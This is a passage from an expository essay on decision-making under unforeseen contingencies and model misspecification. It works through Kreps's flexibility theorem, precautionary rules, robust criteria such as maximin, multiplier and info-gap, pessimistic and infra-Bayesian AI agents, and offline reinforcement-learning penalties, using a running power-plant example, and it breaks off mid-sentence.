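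They also dropped the assumption that a larger menu is never worse. A person who expects to be tempted may prefer a restaurant without desserts, and their theory allows for this by letting some states count in favour of a shorter menu.

Even a unique list of states does not determine their probabilities, since a state can matter because it is likely or because a lot depends on it. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) works towards separating likelihood from stakes by letting the menu depend on events that an observer can see. Krishna and Sadowski's *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's approach to repeated choices, such as how much to save.

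### Unforeseen events or foreseen changes of taste

A preference for flexibility does not show that the diner expects anything unforeseen, since she may know that her appetite varies. Similarly, the company could pay up to 6 to wait for news about demand without suspecting that its table is incomplete.

Kreps (1992), in *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies*, reinterpreted his theorem to address this. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) explains that his idea is to have the agent make a plan that depends on everything she can foresee, then ask whether she would still pay to keep some freedom. The company could sign a contract today to build if demand is high and lease if it is low. If it would pay extra to leave the choice open instead, it must be allowing for something besides demand.

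This is a better test, but the "something" could still be a foreseen change of taste. For example, the managers may expect to become more worried about pollution without being able to write that into a contract. If they suspect a gap in their model, the theorem represents the suspicion as a list of possible payoffs. They might be unable to imagine a generator but still imagine that the plant will, for some reason, turn out to be worth −100. The 2001 paper leaves open whether an agent who foresees every payoff really faces unforeseen contingencies.

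*Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) goes further by comparing people's choice of menu with their later choices from it. If a diner would pay nothing to have salad on the menu but sometimes orders it, she apparently did not foresee one of her own moods. She may also be indifferent and order at random, so Ahn and Sarver check that she would still order the salad if the dishes were slightly different. They prove that if every option that makes a menu more attractive is sometimes chosen from it, the states (here, moods) that explain her choice of menu are a subset of those that explain her orders. The states she did not foresee are the ones that explain only her orders.

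This test shows why the ranking of menus is not enough by itself. An agent will not prepare for a state that she has never thought of in any form, so that state does not affect her ranking. But the test needs many observations, so a company that builds one plant every 20 years would be hard to test. The agent may also learn from the first surprise. Ahn and Sarver also leave out agents who partly suspect that they are missing something.

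Kreps's theorem therefore covers only what the agent allows for, including things she cannot name but whose payoff she can imagine. Hammond's complaint about all-knowing analysts also applies to this work, but the list of states comes from the agent's own choices, so someone needs to supply only the full list of options.

### A precautionary principle from limited awareness

Many people think an agent in this position should be cautious. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A 1998 meeting of scientists, officials and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin produced a stronger statement. It calls for precautions even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

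Some economists had defended the precautionary principle by appealing to option value. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, base it on unawareness instead. In their model, a decision maker must approve or reject a project and can pay for a study first.

To put invented numbers on their model, suppose the project brings a benefit of 10 and has a 50% chance of causing damage, which she thinks would mean a loss of 10. There is a one-in-five chance that a severe hazard she has never conceived of is present, in which case any damage will mean a loss of 100. The study costs 1 and reveals whether the severe hazard is present.

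| Plan | Payoff she calculates | True expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 5 | −4 |
| Reject without a study | 0 | 0 |
| Study, and approve unless a severe hazard appears | 4 | 3 |

If she maximizes expected utility in her own model, she approves the project at once. The study seems a waste of money to her because she cannot think of a result that would change her mind.

But she can learn from experience that her models tend to be incomplete. She has found omissions in her past models, and she knows of none that was complete. Grant and Quiggin argue that this experience supports the belief that she is overlooking something now. It does not give her a probability, so she still cannot calculate what the study is worth. They propose that she use a rule of thumb to exclude some plans and maximize expected utility among the rest.

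Grant and Quiggin's strong rule applies when there is a secure option, which no surprise can make worse. The rule excludes every plan that is open to unfavourable surprises. The decision-maker must then reject the project without studying it, because a study that found a severe hazard would leave her 1 worse off. Grant and Quiggin consider this too conservative. Their modified rule also permits a plan with a fallback that limits the loss to a small, known amount, so she can pay for the study and withdraw if it finds a severe hazard.

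The strong rule beats plain maximization exactly when the plan she would otherwise choose has a lower true expected payoff than the secure option. Grant and Quiggin also prove that the modified rule beats the strong one if an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not. In the example, it does so over a much wider range of probabilities. The study gains 4 if there is no severe hazard and loses 1 if there is, so it is worthwhile unless the chance of a severe hazard exceeds 80 per cent.

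She cannot check any of this herself, because the comparisons use the true payoffs, which she doesn't know. She has to rely on how well such rules have worked in similar cases. A record of past surprises isn't enough, because precaution makes sense only if the surprises were mostly bad, and worse for projects like this one than for the alternative.

The rule also affects who looks for hazards. Suppose a developer receives the benefit of 10 and pays for the study, while the public bears any damage. If the regulator approves everything that looks good in her model, the developer has no reason to pay for a study, which could only lead to rejection. The project goes ahead, and society's expected payoff is −4. If the regulator rejects every project without a study, a developer who understands this will do the study as long as approval seems likely enough, and society's expected payoff rises to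 3. Grant and Quiggin interpret the Wingspread statement's burden of proof this way.

### When every option carries a risk

The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that a strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids every choice. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. They notice losses more than missed gains and tend to believe nature is benign. They also pay attention to dangers that come easily to mind, such as air crashes, and neglect others, such as heat waves.

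He criticizes the strong version of the precautionary principle, but agrees that a small chance of disaster can justify regulation. The Rio Declaration's wording refers to cost-effective measures, so it is hard to argue that it forbids everything.

Grant and Quiggin accept that their principle may rule out every choice unless one option is secure. They reply to Sunstein that people often do have a secure option. All options may carry risks, but people may understand the risks of one option well and those of another poorly. The principle then favours the first, because an ordinary risk analysis leaves out more of the second option's possible harms. Hammond suggests that his subjective evaluations could similarly justify precaution, since an agent can give a low value to a future she does not understand.

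This reply works best when the surprise would come from the agent's own project. If she does not release a new chemical, she avoids whatever unknown effects it has. The reply works less well when the world will change whatever she does. Somebody else will invent the generator, which will reduce the value of the lease from 80 to 60 whether or not the company builds a plant. The lease is not secure, so the strong rule doesn't apply. The company can still prefer the lease because it expects a surprise to hurt the plant more, but then it is estimating and comparing losses, much as Sunstein recommends. It also has to watch for the bias he describes, since a familiar option can look safer than it is.

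### Commitments and growing awareness

An agent can also gain by giving up freedom. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* considers a version in which a driver called Alice faces an opponent who moves first and can predict perfectly how she will respond to his move. Alice gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

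If Alice decides after seeing the other driver's move, she will swerve whenever he drives straight, because that gets her −1 instead of −10. He knows this, so he drives straight. If she has committed to driving straight whatever he does, he swerves and she gets 0. An agent is called *updateless* if it keeps to the policy that was best from its initial point of view, even when later observations make a step in that policy look bad.

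Committing to always drive on is dangerous for Alice if her opponent might be "crazy", meaning that he drives on whatever she does. If the probability of this is *p*, the commitment is worth −10p to her, while a policy of swerving when he drives on is worth −1. She should make the commitment only if *p* is below 10 per cent.

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy opponents. She commits to driving on and expects the opponent to swerve. When he does not, it occurs to her that he may be crazy. If she is "closed-minded", she ignores the thought and drives on. If she is "open-minded", she asks what probability she should have given to a crazy opponent at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If the probability is one half, always driving on would have been worth −5, so she swerves. If it is 5 per cent, always driving on would have been worth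 −0.5, so she keeps her commitment.

Alice changes only the initial model from which she derives her policy. Unlike in ordinary learning, she does not treat her opponent's driving on as evidence about what kind of opponent he is. If she chose the best response to what she saw, she would always swerve, and her commitment would have no effect on a normal opponent.

A normal opponent can still exploit her open-mindedness. If he foresees that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy opponents, he can drive on to make her think of them. She then swerves and gets −1, whereas he would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

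The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies severe risks from advanced AI, also describes a variant in which Alice keeps her old policy whenever revising it would let somebody exploit her. Normal opponents then swerve, but she crashes into every crazy one. If half of all opponents are crazy, Alice averages −5 with this variant and −1 with open-mindedness. In general, no policy can always be both unexploitable and optimal according to the agent's revised view of the starting point. The group prefers the optimal policy and accepts that others will sometimes exploit the agent.

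That seems right in this example, but it depends heavily on the revised probability, and the group leaves open how Alice should set it. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine the probability of a new possibility. An opponent who can influence what Alice thinks of also has a reason to mention only the possibilities that would make her give way.

The group's practical concern is that AI systems may rush into commitments, since in a game of Chicken the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins. An early system might commit to a bargaining position before it has conceived of what the other side considers fair. Open-mindedness would let it reconsider, but might also make its commitments less effective. If others can predict a fixed policy more easily than one that may change, even an open-minded agent may have a reason to make itself closed-minded.

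## Choosing options that do well even if the model is wrong

The company's customers need power this winter, so it may have to choose before it can learn more. In that case, it can consider how well each option would do if its model were wrong, and favour one that would still do fairly well. Statisticians, economists, engineers and AI researchers have all developed decision rules based on this idea.

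### The worst of several models

The simplest of these rules is maximin. The agent calculates each option's expected utility under every model she takes seriously, then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule in the 1940s, and the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a version of it in 1989.

When the company's two forecasters put the probability of high demand at 0.8 and 0.5, the plant's lowest value is 75 and the lease's is 80, so under maximin the company leases. DiGiovanni's rule gives no answer when the chance of the generator is between 1 and 20 per cent, but maximin does. The plant's lowest value is then 52 and the lease's is 76, so the company again leases.

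Maximin's answer depends heavily on which models are included. If the second forecaster had said 0.61, the plant's lowest value would have been 80.5 and the company would have built it. With a forecast of 0.59, the lowest value would have been 79.5 and the company would have leased. The rule also ignores how plausible each model is, so a forecaster with a poor record counts as much as one with a good record. And maximin protects the company only against errors that at least one of the included models covers. If the correct probability is 0.3, the plant is worth 65, a possibility that neither forecast implied.

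### A charge for distance from the model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a method that engineers had developed for controlling systems they could describe only roughly. The agent starts from one reference model, *q*, but considers every other probability distribution, *p*, over the same states. If she simply took the worst of these, she would always assume that low demand was certain and value the plant at 50. Hansen and Sargent therefore add a charge for distance from the reference model:

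V(a) = min over *p* of [expected utility of *a* under *p* + λ × R(p, q)]

R is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *p* from *q*, also called relative entropy. It is the measure of fit in Berk-Nash equilibrium and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. One can imagine an opponent who picks *p* to minimize the company's expected payoff plus λ times R. A low λ puts only a small penalty on distributions far from *q*, so it suits an agent who has little trust in her model. Economists call this way of evaluating options the multiplier criterion.

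Nobody has to search through all the distributions. As *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a chapter of Hansen's online textbook, shows, the worst one multiplies each state's probability by e^(−U/λ) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. States with low utility therefore gain probability. Putting this distribution back into the formula gives

V(a) = −λ log Σ q(s) e^(−U(a, s)/λ)

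For the plant, the sum is 0.8 × e^(−100/λ) + 0.2 × e^(−50/λ).

| λ | Worst-case probability of low demand | Value of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20% | 90 |
| 200 | 24% | 88.9 |
| 50 | 40% | 85.2 |
| 26.3 | 63% | 80 |
| 20 | 75% | 76.5 |
| 10 | 97% | 65.8 |

When λ is 20, for example, the plant's expected utility under the worst distribution is 62.36 and the penalty is 14.15, for a total of 76.51. The lease is worth 80 at every λ because its utility is the same in both states. The company should therefore lease if λ is below about 26.3. The criterion does not determine λ, so the company has to set it another way, such as by asking how easily it could have detected the worst case from its data.

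The company can use the worst-case distribution to find a cautious choice without having to believe that the probability of low demand is 75 per cent. Hansen's chapter still recommends inspecting the distribution, because it shows which errors would do the most damage.

Because V is the minimum over all distributions, it also guarantees that if *p* is the correct one, the option's expected utility is at least V − λ × R(p, q). *Formulation and properties of a divergence used to compare probability measures* (2020) gives bounds of this kind as a main reason for using relative entropy. If the correct probability of high demand is 0.3, the relative entropy is about 0.58. With λ at 20, the plant's expected utility is guaranteed to be at least 76.5 − 11.7 = 64.8, and its actual value is 65.

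Doubting a model does not always change the decision. In one of the chapter's examples, a forecaster wants to minimize half the squared error of her forecast, and her model gives a bell curve. Her best forecast is the average of that curve however much she trusts the model, though this result relies on the bell curve. If the curve's variance is 100, she expects a loss of 50 when she trusts the model fully and 69.3 when λ is 200, but she makes the same forecast. At a λ of 100 or less, the worst-case loss is infinite.

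A drawback of the closed form is that it is the same formula economists use for an agent who trusts her model completely but dislikes risk. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues describe a related criterion that makes the resemblance plain. It replaces relative entropy with another measure of distance. For options like the plant, it equals the expected utility minus the variance divided by 2λ. The variance of the plant's utility is 400, so the plant's value is 86 when λ is 50 and 80 when λ is 20.

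Both versions penalise an option for variation in its listed payoffs. The lease receives no penalty because the company wrote 80 in both columns, not because anyone checked what else could happen to it. The lease is in fact less exposed to the generator than the plant is, but the criterion would have favoured it just as strongly if it had been more exposed.

### Several models, none of them fully trusted

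The company has two forecasters and may suspect that both are wrong. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues provide a criterion for this case. They call a model "structured" if the agent has specific reasons for it, as a government has for the climate models it consults. Every other distribution over the same states is "unstructured", and she considers it only to guard against errors in the structured ones. If Q is the set of structured models, the criterion is

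V(a) = min over *p* of [expected utility of *a* under *p* + C(p, Q)]

C(p, Q) is the distance from *p* to the nearest structured model, so it is zero for structured models and positive for all others. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call it an index of misspecification fear. When it is lower, the agent is more fearful and gives more weight to distributions outside her list. If it is infinite for every unstructured model, she considers only the structured ones and the criterion becomes maximin. On this account, maximin suits someone who dislikes ambiguity and either trusts her list or does not mind that it may be wrong.

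If the distance is λ times the relative entropy, the agent can calculate the multiplier value under each structured model and use the lowest of these values. Suppose the second forecaster now puts the probability of high demand at 0.7.

| Structured models | Value of the plant without fear of misspecification | Value of the plant when λ is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 only | 90 | 85.2 |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 85 | 79.2 |

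The lease is worth 80 throughout. Neither the second forecast nor the fear of misspecification would be enough on its own to make the company lease, but the two together are.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from two rankings. The first reflects what the agent really thinks, and it may leave some pairs of options unranked. She ranks one option above another only if it does at least as well under every structured model, after allowing for misspecification. This resembles DiGiovanni's rule, and it cannot rank the plant and the lease, because the plant is worth more than the lease under one model (85.2) and less under the other (79.2). The second ranking guides her choices and covers every pair, because she has to choose something. Where the first ranking doesn't compare an uncertain option with a sure one, an axiom called caution has her take the sure one, so the company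 leases.

Caution is a strong assumption because it makes the agent as averse to ambiguity as she can be. As a result, we cannot tell from her choices how much of her reluctance comes from disagreement among her models and how much from doubts about all of them. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the two attitudes as bundled together.

Without the axiom, Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues obtain a more general criterion that separates fear of misspecification from attitude to ambiguity. The agent still calculates a value for each structured model, using a λ that reflects her fear of misspecification. She can then combine these values in ways other than taking the lowest, and how she combines them reflects her attitude to ambiguity. Suppose the company fears misspecification as much as before but is neutral about ambiguity. If it gives both forecasts equal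 weight, it values the plant at (85.2 + 79.2)/2 = 82.2 and builds it.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues interpret such a weight as the probability that a model is the closest to the truth of those on the list. It can't be the probability that the model is right if the company thinks that both forecasts are wrong. Exactly one model must still be the closest (leaving ties aside), so the weights can add up to one.

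### Events that the model rules out

None of these calculations has valued the plant at −100. Suppose the company adds a column for the generator but gives it a probability of zero. The worst-case distribution multiplies each probability by e^(−U/λ), so the generator's probability stays at zero. If a distribution gives the generator some probability, its relative entropy is infinite, because the formula divides by the reference model's probability, which is zero. The imaginary opponent would therefore face an infinite penalty for giving the generator any probability. As λ falls, the plant's value approaches 50 but never drops below it.

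The guarantee fails for the same reason. If the correct distribution gives the generator even a small probability, the guaranteed amount is V minus infinity.

A very small probability in the reference model would make a large difference. The table shows the plant's value when λ is 20 and the odds between high and low demand stay at four to one.

| Probability of the generator in the reference model | Value of the plant |
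|---|---|
| 0 | 76.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 76.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 66.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 35.4 |

In the last row, the worst-case distribution gives the generator a probability of 87 per cent. An agent with this λ may therefore be extremely cautious about a remote danger on her list and take no precautions against one that is missing from it.

This limit comes from the theory of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues as well as from the formula. One of their axioms requires the agent to be indifferent between two options if every structured model is certain that they will have the same result. Suppose the company could build an ordinary plant or, at no extra cost, one that it could convert to another use if customers bought generators. The plants differ only if customers buy generators, which the company's models rule out, so the axiom requires indifference. But a company worried about gaps in its models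 should prefer the convertible plant. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues note that their main result still holds without the axiom if the agent uses a measure of distance that can stay finite for events the models rule out.

Mathematicians have developed several measures of this kind. *Formulation and properties of a divergence used to compare probability measures* proposes one because relative entropy cannot compare a design model with a true distribution that includes events the model excludes. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability must move between states, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If all three states are equally far apart, the company could consider every distribution it can reach by moving up to 6 per cent of the probability. In the worst case,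 all 6 per cent moves from high demand to the generator. The plant is then worth 90 − 0.06 × 200 = 78 and the lease 80 − 0.06 × 20 = 78.8, so the company leases.

This solves the problem of zero probabilities but not unawareness, since the company still has to list the generator and say how far it is from the other states. These methods mainly protect an agent against wrong probabilities for states she has thought of.

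### Info-gap theory and the innovation dilemma

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim starts from a different question: how wrong can the model be before an option stops being good enough? His info-gap theory takes its name from the gap between what an agent knows and what she needs to know to choose responsibly. She first decides which outcome she must have. An option's robustness is the largest error in her model that would still leave that outcome guaranteed. She takes the most robust option. In the notation of *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, the robustness of an option *d* is

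α(d, û) = max {α ≥ 0 : r(d, u) ≥ r* for every *u* in U(α, û)}

Here û is the agent's best estimate of an unknown quantity *u*, and U(α, û) contains all values within a distance α of û. The result of option d is r(d, u), and r* is the result she needs.

Ben-Haim thinks this suits decisions about new technology, where probabilities are especially hard to justify. In a reply to a reader of *Managing innovation dilemmas*, he agrees that an agent who knows the probabilities should use them, but says nobody can know the probabilities of inventions that have not yet appeared. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), he combines this with an argument from Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper. People's actions depend on what they know, and nobody can know today what they will discover tomorrow, so nobody can fully predict what they will do tomorrow.

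An "innovation dilemma" arises when a new option looks better than the familiar one but is less well understood. *Policy Dilemma of Innovation* (Ben-Haim, Osteen and Moffitt, 2013) applies the theory to the light brown apple moth, an Australian species that reportedly feeds on more than 250 kinds of plants. Officials found the moth in California in 2007 and began a programme to eradicate it, which included spraying pheromones from the air. One estimate put possible crop losses at $2.6 billion a year. Several entomologists objected that the moth had been there for decades, did no damage and could not be eradicated. A court ruling suspended the spraying in 2008, and officials later decided that eradication was no longer feasible.

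Ben-Haim and colleagues simplify the dispute to three opinions. Optimists expect no losses. Pessimists expect to lose $1.1 billion a year whatever anyone does. Activists believe that a programme costing $0.09 billion will limit the loss to $0.55 billion, for a total of $0.64 billion. But the programme might also harm people's health or lead to economic sanctions, which could push the total above the pessimists' $1.1 billion. The programme is the innovation, and leaving the moth alone is the familiar option with a bad but fairly predictable result.

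To put errors on a scale, suppose for illustration that an error of size 1 could add $0.1 billion to the loss without the programme and $0.5 billion to the loss with it. If officials can accept a loss of up to $1.3 billion, doing nothing has a robustness of (1.3 − 1.1)/0.1 = 2, and the programme has a robustness of (1.3 − 0.64)/0.5 = 1.32.

| Largest acceptable loss | Robustness of doing nothing | Robustness of the programme |
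|---|---|---|
| $1.0 billion | 0 | 0.72 |
| $1.2 billion | 1.0 | 1.12 |
| $1.3 billion | 2.0 | 1.32 |
| $1.5 billion | 4.0 | 1.72 |

The programme is more robust if officials cannot accept a loss above about $1.2 billion, and doing nothing is more robust if they can. Ben-Haim calls this switch a preference reversal. He thinks that whether one should adopt an innovation depends on what one needs. The table also shows that every option becomes less robust as the requirement becomes stricter. Officials who insisted on a loss of no more than $0.64 billion would have no robustness, because any unfavourable error would push the loss above that limit.

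Ben-Haim argues that the most robust option is often also the one most likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probabilities. He gives the case where the result of keeping the old technology is certain. Keeping it is sure to succeed if that result is good enough; otherwise it is sure to fail, and the innovation is at least as likely to succeed. This is correct, but it depends mostly on the certainty. When both options are uncertain, Ben-Haim says only that the connection between robustness and likely success holds in many situations.

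### Whether info-gap theory is only a local test

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a longtime critic of info-gap theory, argues in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) that the theory is just a case of Wald's maximin, because it selects the option that withstands the worst error within the largest range. He also argues that it is unsuitable for severe uncertainty, because it examines only the neighbourhood of the agent's best estimate. The analysis starts from that estimate and moves outwards until the option fails, so nothing beyond that point affects the result.

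Suppose one option works for any error up to 11 per cent and fails for every larger one, while another fails only for errors between 10 and 12 per cent. The first option is more robust, at 11 per cent against 10, although the second works in far more cases. This ranking may be sensible if the agent has good reason to trust her estimate. Under severe uncertainty, though, her estimate may be far from the truth, and then an option's performance near the estimate matters little.

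Ben-Haim replies that maximin and info-gap theory answer different questions. Maximin requires the analyst to say how bad things could get, which people who understand a process poorly often cannot do. Info-gap theory is used to calculate an option's robustness, meaning how much error it can tolerate, and this doesn't require knowing the largest possible error. He denies that this makes the theory local, because the agent can be confident over a wide range if the robustness is large, and is limited to the area near her estimate only if it is small. The analyst has to judge whether the robustness is large.

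Sniedovich seems right about the mathematics, but Ben-Haim is right that it can serve a different purpose. Ben-Haim concedes a lot in his reply to the second objection. To judge whether a robustness of 2 is large, officials need some idea of how far off their estimates might be, which they were supposed not to know.

A related difficulty is that the way one measures errors is likely to affect the outcome, as the philosopher Jan Sprenger points out in a passage quoted in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). If an error of size 1 added $0.3 billion to the programme's loss instead of $0.5 billion, the programme's robustness at a requirement of $1.3 billion would be 2.2, and it would beat doing nothing. The comparison between options therefore depends on how much less officials think they understand one option than the other.

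For the energy company, info-gap theory has one advantage over the multiplier criterion. It can treat the payoffs themselves as uncertain, with no limit to the error, so it can allow for a payoff as low as −100. Suppose the company thinks that its estimate for the plant could be wrong by twice as much as its estimate for the lease, so that an error of size *h* could lower the plant to 90 − 2*h* and the lease to 80 − *h*. If the company needs at least 75, the plant is more robust, because it can tolerate an *h* of up to 7.5 and the lease only 5. If the company needs only 50, the lease is more robust, because it can tolerate an *h* of up to 30 and the plant only 20. The two are equally robust if the company needs 70. The company can make this comparison without having thought of a generator, but it needs a reason to think that the plant's error could be twice as large. As with the catch-all,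 it has to judge which option something unforeseen would hurt more.

### Pessimistic agents

In the methods above, people choose the models or estimates to start from. An artificial agent can instead use its experience to decide which models to consider. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, 2020) describes such an agent. It starts with a long list of world models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability passes a threshold, then applies maximin to that set. A higher threshold brings in more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

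Suppose the agent has narrowed its list to two models that have made the same predictions so far. Both predict that a familiar action will earn 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, but they disagree about an action nobody has tried. The first model, with a probability of 0.96, predicts that the new action will earn 0.9. The second, with a probability of 0.04, implies that it will reduce all later rewards to zero. An agent that maximizes expected reward tries the new action, because its expected reward is 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.864. A pessimistic agent with a threshold of 0.99 has to include both models, because the first model's probability is below the threshold. The worst result of the new action is then zero, so the pessimistic agent chooses the familiar one.

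Observations cannot distinguish these two models until somebody tries the action, so the second keeps its share of the probability whatever else the agent learns. Cohen and Hutter use this to prove that, if the list contains enough models of the second kind, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never cause an unprecedented event, even if its designers have not specified which events to avoid.

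Such an agent would hardly ever explore, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand decisions to a mentor, such as a human. They prove that the agent eventually roughly matches or outperforms the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

The proofs assume that the true model is on the agent's list. The "unknown unknowns" in the paper's title are unknown to the designers, but the agent has a model of each. The result also covers only events that the agent causes, so it does not apply to the generator, which somebody else will invent.

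### Hypotheses that leave questions open

The true model may be too large to include in any list of candidates. An agent is a small part of its world, so it cannot hold a complete description of that world, including itself. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 to address this problem. In their theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can specify some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent values a policy by its lowest expected utility across the set. If the true distribution is anywhere in the set, the hypothesis is correct and the policy will earn at least that value on average.

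In one game, an agent may bet on the colour of a card in each round, gaining 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. The card is always red in even-numbered rounds, but in odd-numbered rounds its colour follows a process too complicated for the agent to represent. Every complete model that an ordinary Bayesian agent considers is therefore wrong about something. An infra-Bayesian agent can adopt the hypothesis "the card is red in even-numbered rounds", which is true and leaves the odd-numbered rounds unspecified. It bets on red in the even-numbered rounds and doesn't bet in the others, so it is sure to gain 50 in 100 rounds.

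The agent can also give probabilities to several such hypotheses and learn which of them hold. Unlike in the usual way of updating, the agent keeps a record, for each distribution in the set, of the utility at stake in the cases that did not occur. Without this record, it might abandon a plan halfway, because the worst distribution for the remaining choices may not be the worst for the whole plan.

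A hypothesis can leave a question open without giving any answer a probability of zero. One about winters and fuel prices that leaves open how else households might get electricity already allows for the generator. The multiplier criterion cannot do this, because its reference model gives a probability to every state and excludes whatever it omits. The agent still needs a utility for each result, and if a hypothesis leaves too much open, every option may have the same terrible worst case.

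The company can avoid this if it knows a limit to its losses that holds whatever causes them. For instance, if its contract lets it end the lease at any time for a fixed fee, it may be able to work out that the lease will never be worth less than 60. Since it knows of no such limit for the plant, maximin then favours the lease. The company can find this limit by reading the contract, without having to imagine what might make it want to leave.

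## Subtracting a penalty for model failure from expected utility

Maximin and the multiplier criterion change how the company calculates an option's value. A simpler idea is to keep the expected utility that the model gives and subtract a model-failure penalty, a charge for how exposed the option is if the model turns out to be wrong:

V(a) = EU(a) − k × F(a)

Here F(a) measures option *a*'s exposure to model failure, and *k* is how much utility the agent would give up to avoid one unit of exposure. This general rule is a reconstruction from narrower ones. AI researchers use a formula of this form to train agents on recorded data, and a recent theory of causal beliefs leads to a similar one.

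Suppose the company thinks its model is more likely to fail if it builds the plant, because building it might prompt somebody to invent an alternative. If *F* is 0.06 for the plant and 0.02 for the lease, the plant is worth 90 − 0.06*k* and the lease 80 − 0.02*k*. Both are worth 75 when *k* is 250, so the company leases only if *k* is higher.

If F is a probability, a *k* of 250 treats every failure as a loss of 250. The generator would reduce the plant's value by only 190 and the lease's by 20, so the penalty would overstate the loss for both options. But F need not be a probability, and a sensible value for *k* depends on what F measures.

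### What F could measure

F could be the probability of an inexplicable outcome, meaning one that every model the agent takes seriously rules out. The rise in snakes after the governor offered his bounty was inexplicable in this sense. This definition misses models that are wrong but never contradicted. For example, F is always zero for the agent who keeps switching between right and left. The definition also doesn't distinguish a pleasant surprise from a ruinous one.

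Another possible penalty is the expected loss of predictive accuracy, meaning how much worse the model's predictions will be if the agent takes the option. This would count against both of the switching agent's options. But a model can be inaccurate about things that don't matter. For example, the company may badly misjudge what its workers will eat in the plant's canteen and lose nothing. Measuring the model's errors in terms of utility avoids this problem.

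F could also be the probability of a failure from which the agent cannot recover. This definition ignores mistakes the agent can survive and learn from, so an option that is easy to undo has a low F. But the agent has to decide what counts as recovery and judge how likely it is after events she cannot describe.

Suppose an outsider knows about the generator and gives it a probability of 6 per cent whichever option the company takes. She also knows that the company could recover from a bad lease but not from a ruined plant. She would fill in F as follows:

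| Meaning of F | Plant | Lease | The company leases if *k* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inexplicable outcome | 0.06 | 0.06 | No value is enough |
| Expected error in the option's predicted utility | 11.4 | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| Chance of a failure without recovery | 0.06 | 0 | 167 |

In the first row, the penalty cannot affect the choice because the generator is equally likely either way. In the second row, setting *k* to 1 gives 78.6 for the plant and 78.8 for the lease, the same totals as a catch-all with a probability of 6 per cent. The totals match only because both errors are unfavourable. The penalty would have been just as large if the generator had made the plant worth 190 more than the company predicted.

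### The worth of a surprise

The snake bounty comes from a theory that also suggests a reason for charging options for surprise. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, extend it to an agent who suspects that her models are incomplete. She gives each action *a* a probability ξ(a) of leading to a surprise. She also has a number v\*, her best guess at the worth of discovering something unforeseeable. In a single period, she values an action at

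V(a) = (1 − ξ(a)) × EU(a) + ξ(a) × v\*

which is the same as

V(a) = EU(a) − ξ(a) × (EU(a) − v\*)

This has the form of a penalty in which F is the chance of surprise and *k* is EU(a) − v\*. The agent no longer has to choose *k* separately, and *k* is larger for an option with a higher expected utility because she would lose more from a surprise. If v\* is above the option's expected utility, *k* is negative and subtracting the penalty raises the option's value.

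Suppose the lease has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a surprise, and v\* is 0, which is 50 below the worst result in the company's original table. The lease is then worth 0.98 × 80 = 78.4. The plant is worth less than that only if its own chance of leading to a surprise exceeds about 12.9 per cent.

| v\* | Value of the lease | Chance of surprise above which the plant is worse |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 76.4 | 7.2% |
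| 0 | 78.4 | 12.9% |
| 50 | 79.4 | 26.5% |
| 100 | 80.4 | It is never worse |

With a 6 per cent chance of surprise for the plant, v\* would have to be below −155 to make the company lease.

Because v\* is the same for every option, equal chances of surprise multiply the difference between two options by 1 − ξ, which shrinks it but cannot reverse their ranking. The formula therefore gives the company no reason to lease if the generator is equally likely to arrive in either case. The theory of Karni and Vierø has the same limitation. The company could use a different v\* for each option, but it would again have to estimate how much an unforeseen event would hurt each one.

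When the agent makes decisions over many periods, v\* includes the value of everything that follows the discovery, such as the better choices she could then make. She also updates her probability of a surprise as she observes more. Halpern and colleagues point out that the prospect of a discovery attracts her only when the options she understands have low value.

### Penalties in learning agents

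In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns to choose actions that earn it reward. In the *offline* version, it learns only from a fixed set of records, such as logs of human driving, and cannot try anything out. One approach is to learn a world model from the records and then train the agent inside the model. But the agent may find actions that seem to earn high reward only because the model is wrong about situations the records don't cover. Nothing corrects the mistake until someone puts the agent to use.

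Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, dealt with this by subtracting a penalty from the reward at every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the general form:

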